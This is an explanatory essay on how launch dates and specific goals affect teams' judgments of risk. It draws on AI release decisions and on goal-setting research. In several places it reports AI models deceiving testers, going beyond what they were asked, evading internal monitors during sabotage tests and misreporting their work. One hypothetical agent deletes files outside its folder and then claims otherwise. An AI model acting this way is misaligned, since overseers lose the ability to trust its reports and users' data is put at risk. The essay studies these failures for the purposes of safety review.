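# How Goals and Deadlines Affect the Perception of Risk Before Product Launches

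## Launch dates, safety reviews and ways to misjudge a risk

Organizations usually set a new product's launch date before they know everything about how the product will behave. The date gives engineers, salespeople and suppliers a shared goal and lets them coordinate their work. Psychologists, management scholars and accident researchers have asked whether such a goal also changes how a team sees danger, and whether people close to a deadline start to see inadequate safety work as sufficient. The problem is especially acute for AI developers, because they release powerful models often and their own leaders decide when a model is safe enough.

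In September 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had to decide whether the safety work on GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it planned to release in October, was enough. In tests, the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what testers had asked without checking with them, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI concluded that the safety work was not enough. It dropped the release one day before its annual developer conference, according to a report by the news agency AFP in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

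Earlier that month, the same company had approved a different model for release. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's most serious level of hacking ability. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026), and launched the model on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. An outsider who knows only the two decisions cannot tell whether either was well judged, because that depends on what the tests covered, how people interpreted the results, and how much danger they were willing to accept.

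### What a safety review contains

A safety review is the testing, expert probing and sign-off that an AI developer completes before releasing a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one version step by step.

OpenAI first specifies which dangerous abilities it will look for in a model: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the automation of AI research. For each ability it sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model counts as High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It counts as Critical if it opens a new kind of route to such harm, with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, for example, a High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one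 can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release and for a Critical model during development.

Capability tests come next. Most are automated, and for each one OpenAI chooses in advance the score at which it will treat a threshold as possibly crossed. Testers use the strongest settings and a variant of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still regards the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to prompt and equip a model after release.

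If the automated results are inconclusive, the company can order what it calls deep dives. These include laboratory studies, assessments by outside evaluators, and red teaming, in which specialists try to make the model cause harm or to get around its safeguards. Deep dives take far longer than an automated test.

Staff then compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways harm could occur, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains. The panel then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the protection insufficient and proposes something stronger. OpenAI asks it to keep further demands "as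 targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The panel only advises, while the company's leadership makes the final decision and a board committee oversees it.

At launch the developer publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests and their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes attempts to get around the model's refusals with prompts and a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. OpenAI kept revising the card after the release. On 9 September it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and on 22 September it corrected scores on a health test that it had run with a faulty configuration. A card therefore records what the company knew and chose to publish on a given day. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also describes its pre-deployment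 evaluations in a system card.

### Why the review falls late

Part of a safety review cannot start until testers have the model the company plans to release. Further training can change how a model behaves, so findings about an earlier version only partly apply. Any earlier stage can overrun, and if the announced launch date doesn't move, the review gets less time.

Suppose a developer reserves the last twenty working days before a launch for its safety review, but training finishes twelve working days late and the launch date stays the same. The testers now have eight days for work they believe needs twenty. Schedule pressure is the gap between the time a task is thought to need and the time allowed for it, which here is twelve days. Automated tests will probably be kept because they run quickly. Expert red teaming and careful reruns of unexplained results are more likely to be cut. The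 best-known compressed review in the field is the one-week test of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

Developers have started to do some checks earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes controls during research, when staff start using a model internally, and when outsiders get access. For GPT-6 Astra, the company introduced alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) that a model had to pass before internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. These earlier checks leave less to do at the end, but someone still has to examine the finished model just before launch.

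### Seeing a risk and accepting it

Risk perception is how likely and how severe a person believes a harm to be. Risk tolerance is how much perceived risk a person or organization is willing to accept. In everyday speech, people blur the two and say that someone who approves a hazardous launch is "taking risks", but the difference becomes clear when both are expressed as numbers.

Consider a harm of fixed size, such as a model destroying a customer's data. Let *p* be the probability that a manager assigns to this harm in the first month after launch, and *t* the highest probability that the manager will accept. The manager launches when *p* ≤ *t*. Two managers, Ana and Ben, both decide to launch. Ana puts the probability at 1 in 1,000 and accepts up to 1 in 100, while Ben puts it at 1 in 20 and accepts up to 1 in 10.

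Suppose a careful reading of the test logs supports Ben's figure of 1 in 20. If both managers see it, Ana withdraws her approval, because 1 in 20 is five times her limit, but Ben still approves the launch, because he already believed that figure. Better information would have stopped Ana's launch, but stopping Ben's would require changing what he stands to gain or lose, or giving the decision to someone with a lower limit. A deadline could have led to either manager's approval by lowering Ana's estimate or raising Ben's limit. Someone who knows only that a manager approved the launch can infer only that the manager's estimate did not exceed the limit.

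OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written partly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has the company first estimate the severity and probability of harm and then decide, under a separate heading, whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI also commits to documenting why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. It has at times treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule that out, which gives a hurried team less room to settle doubts in its own favour.

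A company's tolerance for risk can change for reasons unrelated to the model it is testing. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without such safeguards. It must then avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, disclose the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer commits the company to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable absolute level regardless of what competitors do. The company instead publishes Risk Reports that give its reasoning on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, so readers can see the limit and object if they find it too high.

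### Four routes to "adequate"

In a hypothetical test, a tester asks an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, to tidy one shared folder. In a few of several hundred runs, the agent deletes files elsewhere and then reports that it worked only in the shared folder. This is an anomaly, a result that differs from what the design or test plan predicted, whether or not it causes harm. A week later, the team calls its safety work adequate. The team could have come to say this in four ways.

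Perhaps nobody noticed, because the automated score measured only whether the folder ended up tidy and no one had time to read the logs. A reviewer who relied on the agent's own summary would also have been misled. This danger is real. Prokerala's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as faulting GPT-6.1 Astra partly for how it reported its work to users.

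Or a tester noticed the deletion but explained it away, deciding that the test environment was badly set up and that a real customer's system would have blocked it. Such explanations are sometimes right, as the faulty health test of GPT-6 Astra shows. The tester's mistake was accepting this one without rerunning the test in a corrected environment, which would have shown whether it was right.

The team may also have understood the finding and accepted it, judging that the deletions were rare, that customers keep backups and that a delay would cost too much. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a broadly similar decision. It reports that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI still released the model, with added monitoring, and pointed out that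 it was less likely overall to break security and safety restrictions. The company may or may not have judged the danger correctly.

Finally, someone may have known that the problem was serious and hidden it from the people who sign off, or from the public.

A team that overlooks the warning or explains it away is making a sincere misjudgment, because it believes its work is adequate when the evidence at hand does not support that belief. A team that understands the risk correctly and accepts it is knowingly making a trade-off, and one that conceals the risk is being deceitful. All four can lead to the same published sentence, so an investigator needs other evidence to tell them apart.

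| Route | What an investigator would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Not noticed | The anomaly is in the raw logs, but no message or report from before the launch mentions it. The same people are alarmed when they see it later. |
| Explained away | Notes from the time describe the anomaly and give a harmless cause that nobody tested. Private estimates of the danger are as low as the public ones. |
| Understood and accepted | A dated estimate, close to what independent experts would give, stands beside a reason for going ahead. Often there are precautions too, such as limited access or a plan for withdrawal. |
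| Known and concealed | Private estimates are higher than those given to the board, regulators or customers. Drafts contain findings that someone later removed. |

The best evidence of how people judged a risk is what they wrote privately before anyone knew how the launch would turn out. After an accident, people have strong reasons to say they never saw the warning, and some will misremember how clear it was. The outcome is also weak evidence of whether a launch was reckless, because luck affects whether it does harm.

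A company can also misjudge a risk in several ways at once. For example, a tester reports the deletions as serious, a manager under schedule pressure shortens this to "minor environment issue", and the executive who approves the launch never hears of them. The company then has no single belief about the risk, because these three people believe different things. In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, the warning did reach decision-makers. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and the company acted on them.

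The verdict may simply have been correct. A short review is adequate if there were few open questions and the tests answered them.

### Four views of the effect of goals and dates

Scholars and practitioners disagree about which of these usually happens and how far the goal itself is responsible. One camp blames specific goals themselves. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2020) argues that such goals narrow attention and distort people's appetite for risk.

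Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists who developed goal-setting theory, defend the use of goals. In their view, problems come from badly chosen goals, and a team that neglects safety while trying to meet a launch date needs better goals, including one for safety.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan and the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen focus on the organization rather than the individual goal. Competition, budgets and habit gradually change what people consider safe, until they accept as normal an anomaly that would once have stopped the work. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

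Some AI developers hold that short testing periods and firm launch dates can be sound. OpenAI argues that more frequent releases call for automated tests that can keep pace, with periodic deeper studies to check those tests. It expects most releases to need few new safeguards because earlier ones still apply. After reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews, Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI said automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. A related argument is that the review before launch need not catch everything if the developer watches for problems in use and improves the safeguards in response, an approach called iterative deployment.

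## The case that specific goals narrow attention and invite risk

Critics of goal setting accept that goals work. When Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed nearly 400 studies in 1990, they found that people with a specific, challenging goal, such as selling 50 magazine subscriptions, usually did better than people told only to "do your best". A specific goal directs attention to the work that counts toward it. A challenging goal is higher than people's current results, so they work harder and longer to reach it.

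Ordóñez and colleagues argued in 2009 that a goal's specificity and difficulty cause harm as well as motivation. People who concentrate on one measure have less attention for everything else, and people who badly want to reach a target may gamble or lie to do it. If this is right, managers cannot avoid the side effects simply by choosing better targets, because a goal that was neither specific nor difficult would motivate people much less, but Locke and Latham reject that conclusion.

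The critics would keep goals but treat them like a prescription drug, with careful dosing and supervision, and they supply a warning label of ten questions. Ordóñez uses goals to swim a mile, breaking the laps into smaller sets, according to Eller Executive Education's *How Should We Be Using Goals* (2018).

A launch date is a very specific goal, and it is often hard to meet. It is also easier to check whether a team met the date than whether its safety review was thorough. The critics' example of a rushed launch is the Ford Pinto, whose managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed. But most of their evidence comes from experiments on students, not from product launches.

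### What people miss while pursuing a goal

Barry Staw and Richard Boettger (1990) asked students to proofread a paragraph, supposedly for their business college's brochure, that contained both grammatical mistakes and blatant errors of content. They gave some students the explicit goal of correcting the grammar, gave others the goal of correcting the content, and told a third group only to do their best. Ordóñez and colleagues report that the students without a specific goal were more likely to correct both kinds of error.

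This is probably the most useful of the attention experiments for thinking about a safety review. A tester assigned to measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests is like a student told to fix the grammar, and may miss a different kind of strange result in the same transcripts. The experiment differs from a review in that its goals specified which errors to look for, while a launch date only sets when the search ends. Each student also worked alone on one paragraph, whereas a developer can assign different reviewers to look for different things.

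The critics also cite an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris (1999). Viewers watched a video of two groups passing basketballs, one in white shirts and one in dark, and counted the passes among the players in white. Partway through, a person in a gorilla suit walked into the scene, thumped its chest and walked off. Ordóñez and colleagues write that most viewers failed to notice the gorilla, although the figure in the original study was closer to half. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to see something in plain view because attention is elsewhere.

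The gorilla experiment shows that a person can sincerely report seeing nothing unusual when something very unusual was on the screen. It is weaker evidence about goals, because viewers were told to count but the experiment did not compare a hard numerical target with "do your best", the comparison that matters for goal-setting research. The gorilla was also gone within seconds, whereas a deleted file or a false report from an AI agent stays in the logs, where a second reader, if the schedule allows for one, can find it the next day.

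Max Bazerman, one of the four critics, had already extended the idea from vision to judgment. In *Bounded Awareness* (2005), he and Chugh argue that decision makers systematically ignore valuable information that is readily available to them. For example, a team can make a decision without considering a relevant log on its own server.

Goals can also crowd out other goals. James Shah, Ron Friedman and Arie Kruglanski (2002) gave the name goal shielding to the way people protect a goal they are committed to by pushing competing goals out of mind. Ordóñez and colleagues cite their work for the finding that people with several goals tend to concentrate on only one. Shielding is useful, since someone who kept reconsidering every other aim would finish very little. But a tester who wants both to ship on Friday and to understand an odd result may think about the result less and less as Friday approaches.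 The research concerns competing goals within one person. In a company, the two goals can belong to different people, and then one person's shielding does not stop the other from speaking up.

Which goal people favor seems to depend partly on which is easier to measure. Stephen Gilliland and Ronald Landis (1992) gave participants in a stock-selection task one goal for the quantity of their work and another for its quality. When both goals were difficult, participants gave up quality to reach the quantity goal. Similarly, a safety review team might complete all forty scheduled tests by running each one badly. The comparison is fairly close because a review also combines a countable part (tests finished, days left) with a part that takes judgment. However, we can't tell from this result whether participants believed their hurried selections were good or knowingly traded quality for quantity.

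A safety standard can itself become the narrow goal. Ann Tenbrunsel and colleagues (2000) argued that organizations subject to pollution rules concentrate on meeting the specific, measurable standard and lose sight of protecting the environment. Similarly, if an AI developer sets a pass mark for an automated safety test, its staff may focus on the score instead of the model's safety, and they may stop looking for problems once the model passes. Ordóñez and colleagues describe stopping at the target as treating a goal as a ceiling, as when a salesperson meets the monthly quota early and spends the rest of the month playing golf.

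Narrow focus is most harmful when nobody yet knows the right way to do the job. Earley, Connolly and Ekegren proposed in *Goals, Strategy Development, and Task Performance* (1989) that the benefit of specific, difficult goals disappears or reverses on novel tasks that allow many strategies. In the first of three experiments, 34 students predicted the value of 100 companies' stock from three cues, with either a hard target or an instruction to do their best. The target did not give its usual advantage. Someone trying to meet a target has little reason to try a different method, even if the current one is poor. Testing a new AI model is this kind of task, because the model's most worrying behaviour may be something nobody has written a test for.

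### Confidence once a decision is made

In all these experiments, people overlook or neglect something. A team might also notice a danger but underestimate it. The 2009 article has little on this, because its section on risk is about what people are willing to gamble. Research on mindsets is more relevant.

Psychologists who study goal pursuit distinguish a deliberative mindset, in which a person is weighing whether to do something, from an implemental mindset, in which the person has decided and is planning how. Keller and Gollwitzer (2017) report in *Mindsets Affect Risk Perception* that people in the implemental mindset judge their own risks more optimistically. They also describe an experiment in which participants tried to control a light by pressing or not pressing a button. When the light came on often, participants in the implemental mindset tended to believe they were causing it,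 while those in the deliberative mindset mostly doubted it.

Announcing a launch date could shift a team's mindset from deciding whether the product should go out to working out how to get it out in time. If the laboratory result carries over, the same test log would look less alarming after the announcement, and the people reading it would sincerely see it that way. Applying the result to launch teams is conjecture, because the experiments induced a mindset only briefly, in individuals who, unlike safety testers, had no professional duty to be suspicious.

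### The due date as a reference point

The critics' claim about risk rests on better-developed theory. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory (1979), people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Heath, Larrick and Wu argue in *Goals as Reference Points* (1999) that a goal can be that point.

In *Reference dependence*, Collins describes one of their illustrations, in which two women usually do 25 sit-ups. Sally sets a goal of 31 and Trish sets a goal of 39. Both stop, very tired, after 35. Although they have done the same exercise, Sally can enjoy a gain because she is four above her goal, while Trish is four below hers and has a loss to regret.

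Prospect theory adds two further properties. Loss aversion means that a loss hurts more than a gain of the same size pleases. Diminishing sensitivity means that each further step away from the reference point matters less than the one before: the difference between one and two days late feels larger than the difference between 21 and 22. A commonly used formula captures both:

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 when *x* is zero or more

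*v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 when *x* is negative

Here *x* is the distance from the reference point and *v*(*x*) is how good or bad that distance feels. Sally's four extra sit-ups have a value of about 3.4, and Trish's four missing sit-ups have a value of about −7.6. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the numbers 0.88 and 2.25 from choices between monetary gambles, so applying them to sit-ups or days is only an illustration. The full theory also covers how people weigh probabilities, which the following example leaves out.

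Suppose a safety test has produced a result that nobody can explain. If the team repeats the test, it will ship on day 10. If it skips the repeat, there is an even chance that nothing further turns up and it ships on day 0, or that the problem comes back in the final checks and delays shipping until day 21. On average, skipping causes a longer delay, 10.5 days instead of 10.

Let *x* be the number of days by which the team beats its due date, so that *x* is negative if the team is late. If the due date is day 0, repeating the test makes the team ten days late:

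−2.25 × 10^0.88 = −17.1

If the team skips the repeat test, it finishes either on time, which scores 0, or 21 days late, which scores −32.8. The average is −16.4, slightly better than the −17.1 for repeating the test, so the team skips it.

If the due date moves to day 30 and nothing else changes, repeating the test means shipping 20 days early, which is worth 14.0. Skipping it means shipping either 30 days early, worth 19.9, or nine days early, worth 6.9. The average is 13.4, so this time the team repeats the test.

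| Due date | Score for repeating the test | Score for skipping it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | −17.1 | −16.4 | Skip |
| Day 10 | 0 | −5.5 | Repeat |
| Day 30 | 14.0 | 13.4 | Repeat |

Diminishing sensitivity produces the reversal between day 0 and day 30. With a due date of day 0, the first ten days of lateness subtract 17.1 points and the next eleven subtract only 15.7. A team that has accepted being late therefore has comparatively little to lose from being much later, and a chance of being on time looks attractive. With a due date of day 30, the gamble looks unattractive because finishing ten days earlier would add only 6.0 points to the safe option, while finishing eleven days later would subtract 7.0.

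Loss aversion doesn't affect either choice, because the factor of 2.25 multiplies both scores when every outcome is late and doesn't apply when every outcome is early. The argument so far therefore doesn't depend on how general loss aversion is, which researchers dispute. Loss aversion does matter when the due date is day 10. Repeating the test then meets the date exactly, while skipping it risks a loss that is weighted by 2.25, so repeating scores much higher in the model.

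So the model predicts gambling only when the careful option already means missing the date. With these numbers, the team skips the test if the due date is day 0 or day 1, and repeats it if the due date is day 2 or later. The temptation to gamble is also weak. If the bad outcome were day 22 instead of day 21, a team with a due date of day 0 would repeat the test. A reference point of this kind could tip a close decision, but a team would need a stronger push to accept a clearly bad gamble.

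The team in the example also knows the odds, so the due date affects its risk tolerance but not its risk perception. The scores measure only days and leave out harm to customers. A team that included that harm would have another reason to repeat the test.

There is also evidence outside questionnaires that people treat goals as reference points. *Where There's Hope, There's Life*, an article on hope in health care, describes an analysis of 2.5 million professional golf putts. Par, the number of strokes a good golfer expects to need on a hole, serves as the goal. Professionals made a higher share of their putts for par, where a miss means falling short, than of comparable putts to beat par, even though each stroke counts the same in the final score. The golfers could respond to a threatened loss by taking more care, but a product team that has used all its overtime may be able to catch up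 only by dropping something.

Teams usually have more than one goal. In four studies of people's progress on academic and fitness goals, *Multiple Goals as Reference Points* found that succeeding at one goal while failing at the other felt worse than the sum of the separate pleasure and pain. A team that finishes an excellent safety review three weeks late may therefore get little satisfaction from the review.

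### Do people with goals gamble more?

Richard Larrick, Chip Heath and George Wu tested the prediction in *Goal-Induced Risk Taking in Negotiation and Decision Making* (2009) by comparing people who had specific, challenging goals with people whose goals were vague or less challenging. According to Ordóñez and colleagues, the people with specific, challenging goals chose riskier gambles and strategies. In negotiations they made larger demands, which destroyed value that the two sides could have shared.

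Making a large demand in a negotiation is also a gamble, because the other side may walk away. In 2002, Adam Galinsky, another of the critics, and his colleagues found that negotiators with stretch goals reached an impasse more often. These experiments are the best support for the claim that goals make people more willing to take risks, because the researchers assigned the goals and could compare otherwise similar groups. But the participants bore the consequences themselves, whereas much of the danger in a product launch falls on customers and strangers. The experiments do not show whether a goal makes people more willing to risk someone else's safety.

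The critics add cases from business and mountaineering. In 1976 the chairman of Continental Illinois Bank announced that within five years its lending would match that of any other bank. The bank, which had been conservative in corporate finance, began aggressively seeking borrowers and bought risky loans from smaller banks. After massive defaults, the government had to rescue it. On Mount Everest in 1996, eight climbers died after two experienced guides made risky decisions on the way to the summit. The management scholar Christopher Kayes attributes the disaster to "destructive goal pursuit". These cases show that goals could narrow attention and invite risk when the stakes are high, but not how often this happens. The critics chose cases that ended badly, and plenty of banks and climbers with ambitious goals came to no harm.

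Taking more risk to reach a goal can also be sensible. In *Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals*, Jarecki and Rieskamp studied people who had to reach a minimum total in a limited number of choices, such as "at least $100 in five choices". They point out that the best choice under such a requirement can differ from the one with the highest expected value. If anything below $100 is worthless, someone with $60 and one choice left gains nothing from a safe $20 and does better with a gamble that might pay $40, even if the gamble pays less on average.

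The gamble is a mistake only if the person exaggerates the importance of the goal, so the critics' description of risk preferences as "distorted" doesn't always apply. Some launch dates are like the $100 minimum, such as when a product must reach shops before a holiday. Others are arbitrary, and missing them by ten days would do little harm. A team that treats an arbitrary date as essential takes risks with little to gain.

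People also respond to goals differently. *The effectiveness of assigned goals in complex financial decision making* (2006) found that men risked more resources than women in a complex financial task, and that the effect of assigned goals on risk taking depended on gender. The average effect may therefore not predict how a particular team will respond.

Who set the goal may also matter. In *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment*, Lee, Keil and colleagues (2024) gave students one minute to circle every letter "a" in a passage. One group chose its own targets, a second received the same targets from the experimenters, and a third inherited them from a predecessor who had failed. After learning of the failure, participants divided two more minutes between the old target and a new one. Those who had set the old target gave it 71% of that time, compared with 60% for those who had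 received it and 51% for those who had inherited it. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically reliable, and the analysis covered just 31 sets of three students. Still, the result suggests that the executive who announced a launch date may be the wrong person to decide whether to abandon it.

Lee and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from an earlier study of software projects, in which specific or extremely difficult goals made decision makers less willing to continue a project that had run into trouble. A precise target makes failure harder to deny. A team that misses a set date has to discuss why, whereas a team told to "ship when ready" can drift for months without anyone having to admit that something is wrong.

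Researchers have found a similar link between goals and risk in AI systems. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) gave six language models an investment task. Prompts that encouraged a model to set its own goals nearly doubled the rate of bankruptcy and raised the share of choices that went to the riskiest option from 26–32% to 38–42%, with no change in expected return. Telling the models to maximize their reward did not have this effect. Language models learn from human writing, so the result is not independent evidence about human psychology, but it matters to developers who give such systems targets.

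### Misreporting a near miss

The critics' last argument concerns honesty. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, gave 154 students seven one-minute rounds to make as many words as they could from seven letters, with different letters each round. One group was told "do your best". A second had a goal of nine words per round, which only about one in ten people had reached in a pilot study. A third had the same goal and could keep $2 for each round in which they met it.

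Afterwards the students checked their own work with a dictionary and marked on a separate answer sheet whether they had made at least nine valid words in each round. With the experimenters out of the room, they put their workbooks and answer sheets into different sealed boxes, and believed that nobody could connect the two. But a final round used a unique set of letters for each student, which let the researchers match each workbook to its answer sheet without learning anyone's name.

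| Instruction | Students | Overstated at least once | Overstated after making eight valid words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 rounds (14.8%) |
| Nine words, no bonus | 44 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 rounds (34.5%) |
| Nine words, $2 per round | 53 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 rounds (48.5%) |

Students with a goal overstated their results more often, even when they had no money to gain. The bonus seemed to increase overstating further, but the difference between the two goal groups was not statistically significant. The goal did not clearly improve the students' work. The groups averaged 5.5, 5.8 and 6.2 valid words, and the differences could be due to chance. Goals usually help by making people persist, and Schweitzer and colleagues argue that the one-minute limit left no room for that.

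Students overstated their results most often when they had just missed the target. Students with goals who reported some misses truthfully and overstated others averaged 5.0 valid words in the truthful rounds and 7.5 in the false ones. A narrow miss is more annoying than a wide one, and claiming nine words after making eight is a small lie that is easy to excuse.

Some students may have miscounted by accident, since eight is the number most easily mistaken for nine. Students who were told only to do their best made this error about 15% of the time, and the rates in the two goal groups were roughly 20 and 34 percentage points higher. The researchers also reasoned that carelessness should produce errors in both directions. Students without a goal understated their results about as often as they overstated them, while students with goals made far more errors in their own favour. The students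 with goals also had at least 25 minutes for a simple count, and the first nine lines of each of their pages were numbered.

The experiment is evidence about dishonesty, because the students could see how many words they had, and what changed was the number they reported. The equivalent in a safety review is a team that knows its model failed a test and writes that it passed. The experiment tells us little about a team that has misread the test. Some students may have convinced themselves that a doubtful ninth word counted, which would be closer to sincere error, and comparing errors in each direction cannot rule that out. Adam Barsky, whose 2007 model of goal setting and ethics Ordóñez and colleagues cite, argues that goals make ethical problems harder to recognize and misconduct easier to rationalize. If so, some people who begin by exaggerating a report may come to believe it, but the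 experiment did not measure beliefs.

Later research mostly agrees with the original finding. Nishioka's *Goal-setting and unethical behavior* summarizes studies in which people lied more under difficult, specific goals than under easy or vague ones, and more when they missed a goal narrowly than when they missed it by a lot. Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* describes an experiment with 159 undergraduates in which high performance goals produced more cheaters. The researchers warned against setting one such goal after another, which is relevant to companies that release a new model every few months. *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (Welsh, Bush and colleagues, 2019) found that outcome goals had worse ethical effects when they were difficult, while learning goals reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance.

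Not every experiment reproduces the finding. In *Managing in the new normal* (2022), an experiment on remote work, participants lied more in the second work session than in the first, but the type of goal setting made no detectable difference. Nobody seems to have pooled the experiments on assigned goals and lying in a meta-analysis. The closest meta-analysis, *Academic Cheating, Achievement Orientations, and Culture Values* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), covers students' general attitudes to achievement, not targets set by someone else. The size of the effect therefore remains uncertain, although its direction is reasonably well supported.

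In the early 1990s the American retailer Sears gave its car-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour. Schweitzer and colleagues recount that California regulators found its shops had made unnecessary repairs 90% of the time, and that the chairman admitted the goal-setting process had contributed. Customers could not tell which repairs they needed. Schweitzer and colleagues expect goals to cause less dishonesty where others can see the work and hold people to account. In a safety review, a colleague can rerun an automated test and compare the scores, but will find it much harder to check a tester's claim to have read several hundred logs carefully.

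## The case that badly chosen goals are to blame, not goal setting

In Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's view, a company like Sears chose the wrong target. Its quota of $147 an hour rewarded billed work, and Sears set no comparable target for honest diagnosis. By the same reasoning, the remedy for a rushed launch is to add a safety goal.

### What the theory predicts

Both sides accept the core finding of goal-setting theory, that specific, difficult goals raise performance. In meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, people given such goals outperform people told to do their best by roughly 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with such a goal does better than about two-thirds to four-fifths of those told to do their best.

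A goal directs people's attention, makes them work harder and longer, and prompts them to use or look for better methods. In the week before a launch, engineers might drop their side projects, work faster, stay late and find a way to run two tests at once.

The narrowed attention that critics describe is therefore part of how a goal is supposed to work. In the proofreading experiment, students with a grammar goal concentrated on grammar, as instructed. An employer who also wanted content errors corrected should have asked for both. This reply is convincing when the employer knows in advance which kinds of error matter.

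In 2006 Locke and Latham wrote that performance rises linearly with the difficulty of the goal, as long as the person is committed to the goal, can reach it and has no conflicting goals. A team that must ship on Friday and also finish twenty days of testing in eight has conflicting goals and probably can't reach both. The theory doesn't predict good results in that case, so a botched safety review doesn't refute it.

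But if this defence treats every disaster as a case of badly chosen goals, no disaster could count as evidence against goal setting. To test Locke and Latham's view, researchers would have to give a team a sensible safety goal and enough time to meet it, then see whether the team still neglected safety.

### The 2009 exchange

The two sides argued in *Academy of Management Perspectives*, a journal that explains management research to non-specialists. Locke and Latham wrote a scathing reply to *Goals Gone Wild*. CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild* quotes their advice that the critics "abandon their roles as reporters with an axe to grind". The critics, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, answered the same year in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009).

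Locke and Latham's main charge was that the critics relied on anecdotes from the press. The charge is wrong about the article as a whole, which also cited experiments on proofreading, gambling and misreporting, but it is fair about the business cases. A disaster that follows an ambitious goal does not show that the goal caused it, and the critics agree that anecdotes cannot prove causes.

They still answered with more anecdotes. In 2002 General Motors had 28.2% of the American market for cars and light trucks and set out to reach 29%. Executives wore pins with the number 29, and the company expanded its interest-free loans although it was losing money on each vehicle. But GM had been losing market share for decades and might have offered the same discounts without a numerical goal.

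Ordóñez and colleagues defend anecdotes with a comparison to the arthritis drug Vioxx, which American regulators approved in 1999 after rigorous trials. Scattered reports of heart attacks soon followed, but the manufacturer, Merck, dismissed them and withdrew the drug only in 2004, after pharmacists had filled more than 80 million prescriptions. The comparison is a good reason to investigate anecdotes, but not to believe them without investigation.

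The critics also point out that one large harm can outweigh many benefits. Suppose a demanding launch date earns a company an extra $1 million on each of 99 launches and causes a $200 million accident on the hundredth. The company loses about $1 million per launch on average. Yet an experiment with 50 teams would probably include no accident. We can therefore learn little about rare disasters from average gains in performance, however well established those gains are.

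Locke and Latham accepted that goals had led students to overstate their scores, but asked, "is this a typical finding?" The critics conceded that it was not, but replied that the usual experiments could not have produced it, because participants have no chance to lie about their output when the researcher counts it. Most of the tasks also give participants no opportunity to take an unhealthy risk, and researchers seldom measure what participants neglect.

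The critics are right that four hundred experiments in which nobody could cheat contain no evidence on whether goals cause cheating. Experiments that record only output also cannot show what safety risks people ignored to produce it. But this lack of evidence doesn't establish that these harms are common. An experiment that makes lying easy can show that goals increase lying, but not how often employees get the same opportunity.

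Locke and Latham added that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals. The critics agreed but called the proposed remedies mild and mostly untested. By this point both sides accepted that goals can do harm but disagreed about how much and whether better goals would prevent it. The critics admitted that they could not yet say when managers should use goals or abandon them. Latham and Locke (2009) replied once more in *Science and Ethics*, whose subtitle is about what should count as evidence against goal setting.

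### The Ford Pinto

According to Ordóñez and colleagues, Ford was losing customers to small foreign cars in the late 1960s when its executive Lee Iacocca announced the Pinto, which would weigh under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and be on sale in 1970. Managers signed off on safety checks that had not been done, including one on the fuel tank, which sat behind the rear axle with less than ten inches of crush space. After Ford discovered that the car could catch fire when hit from behind, executives calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a repair. The critics put the death toll at 53.

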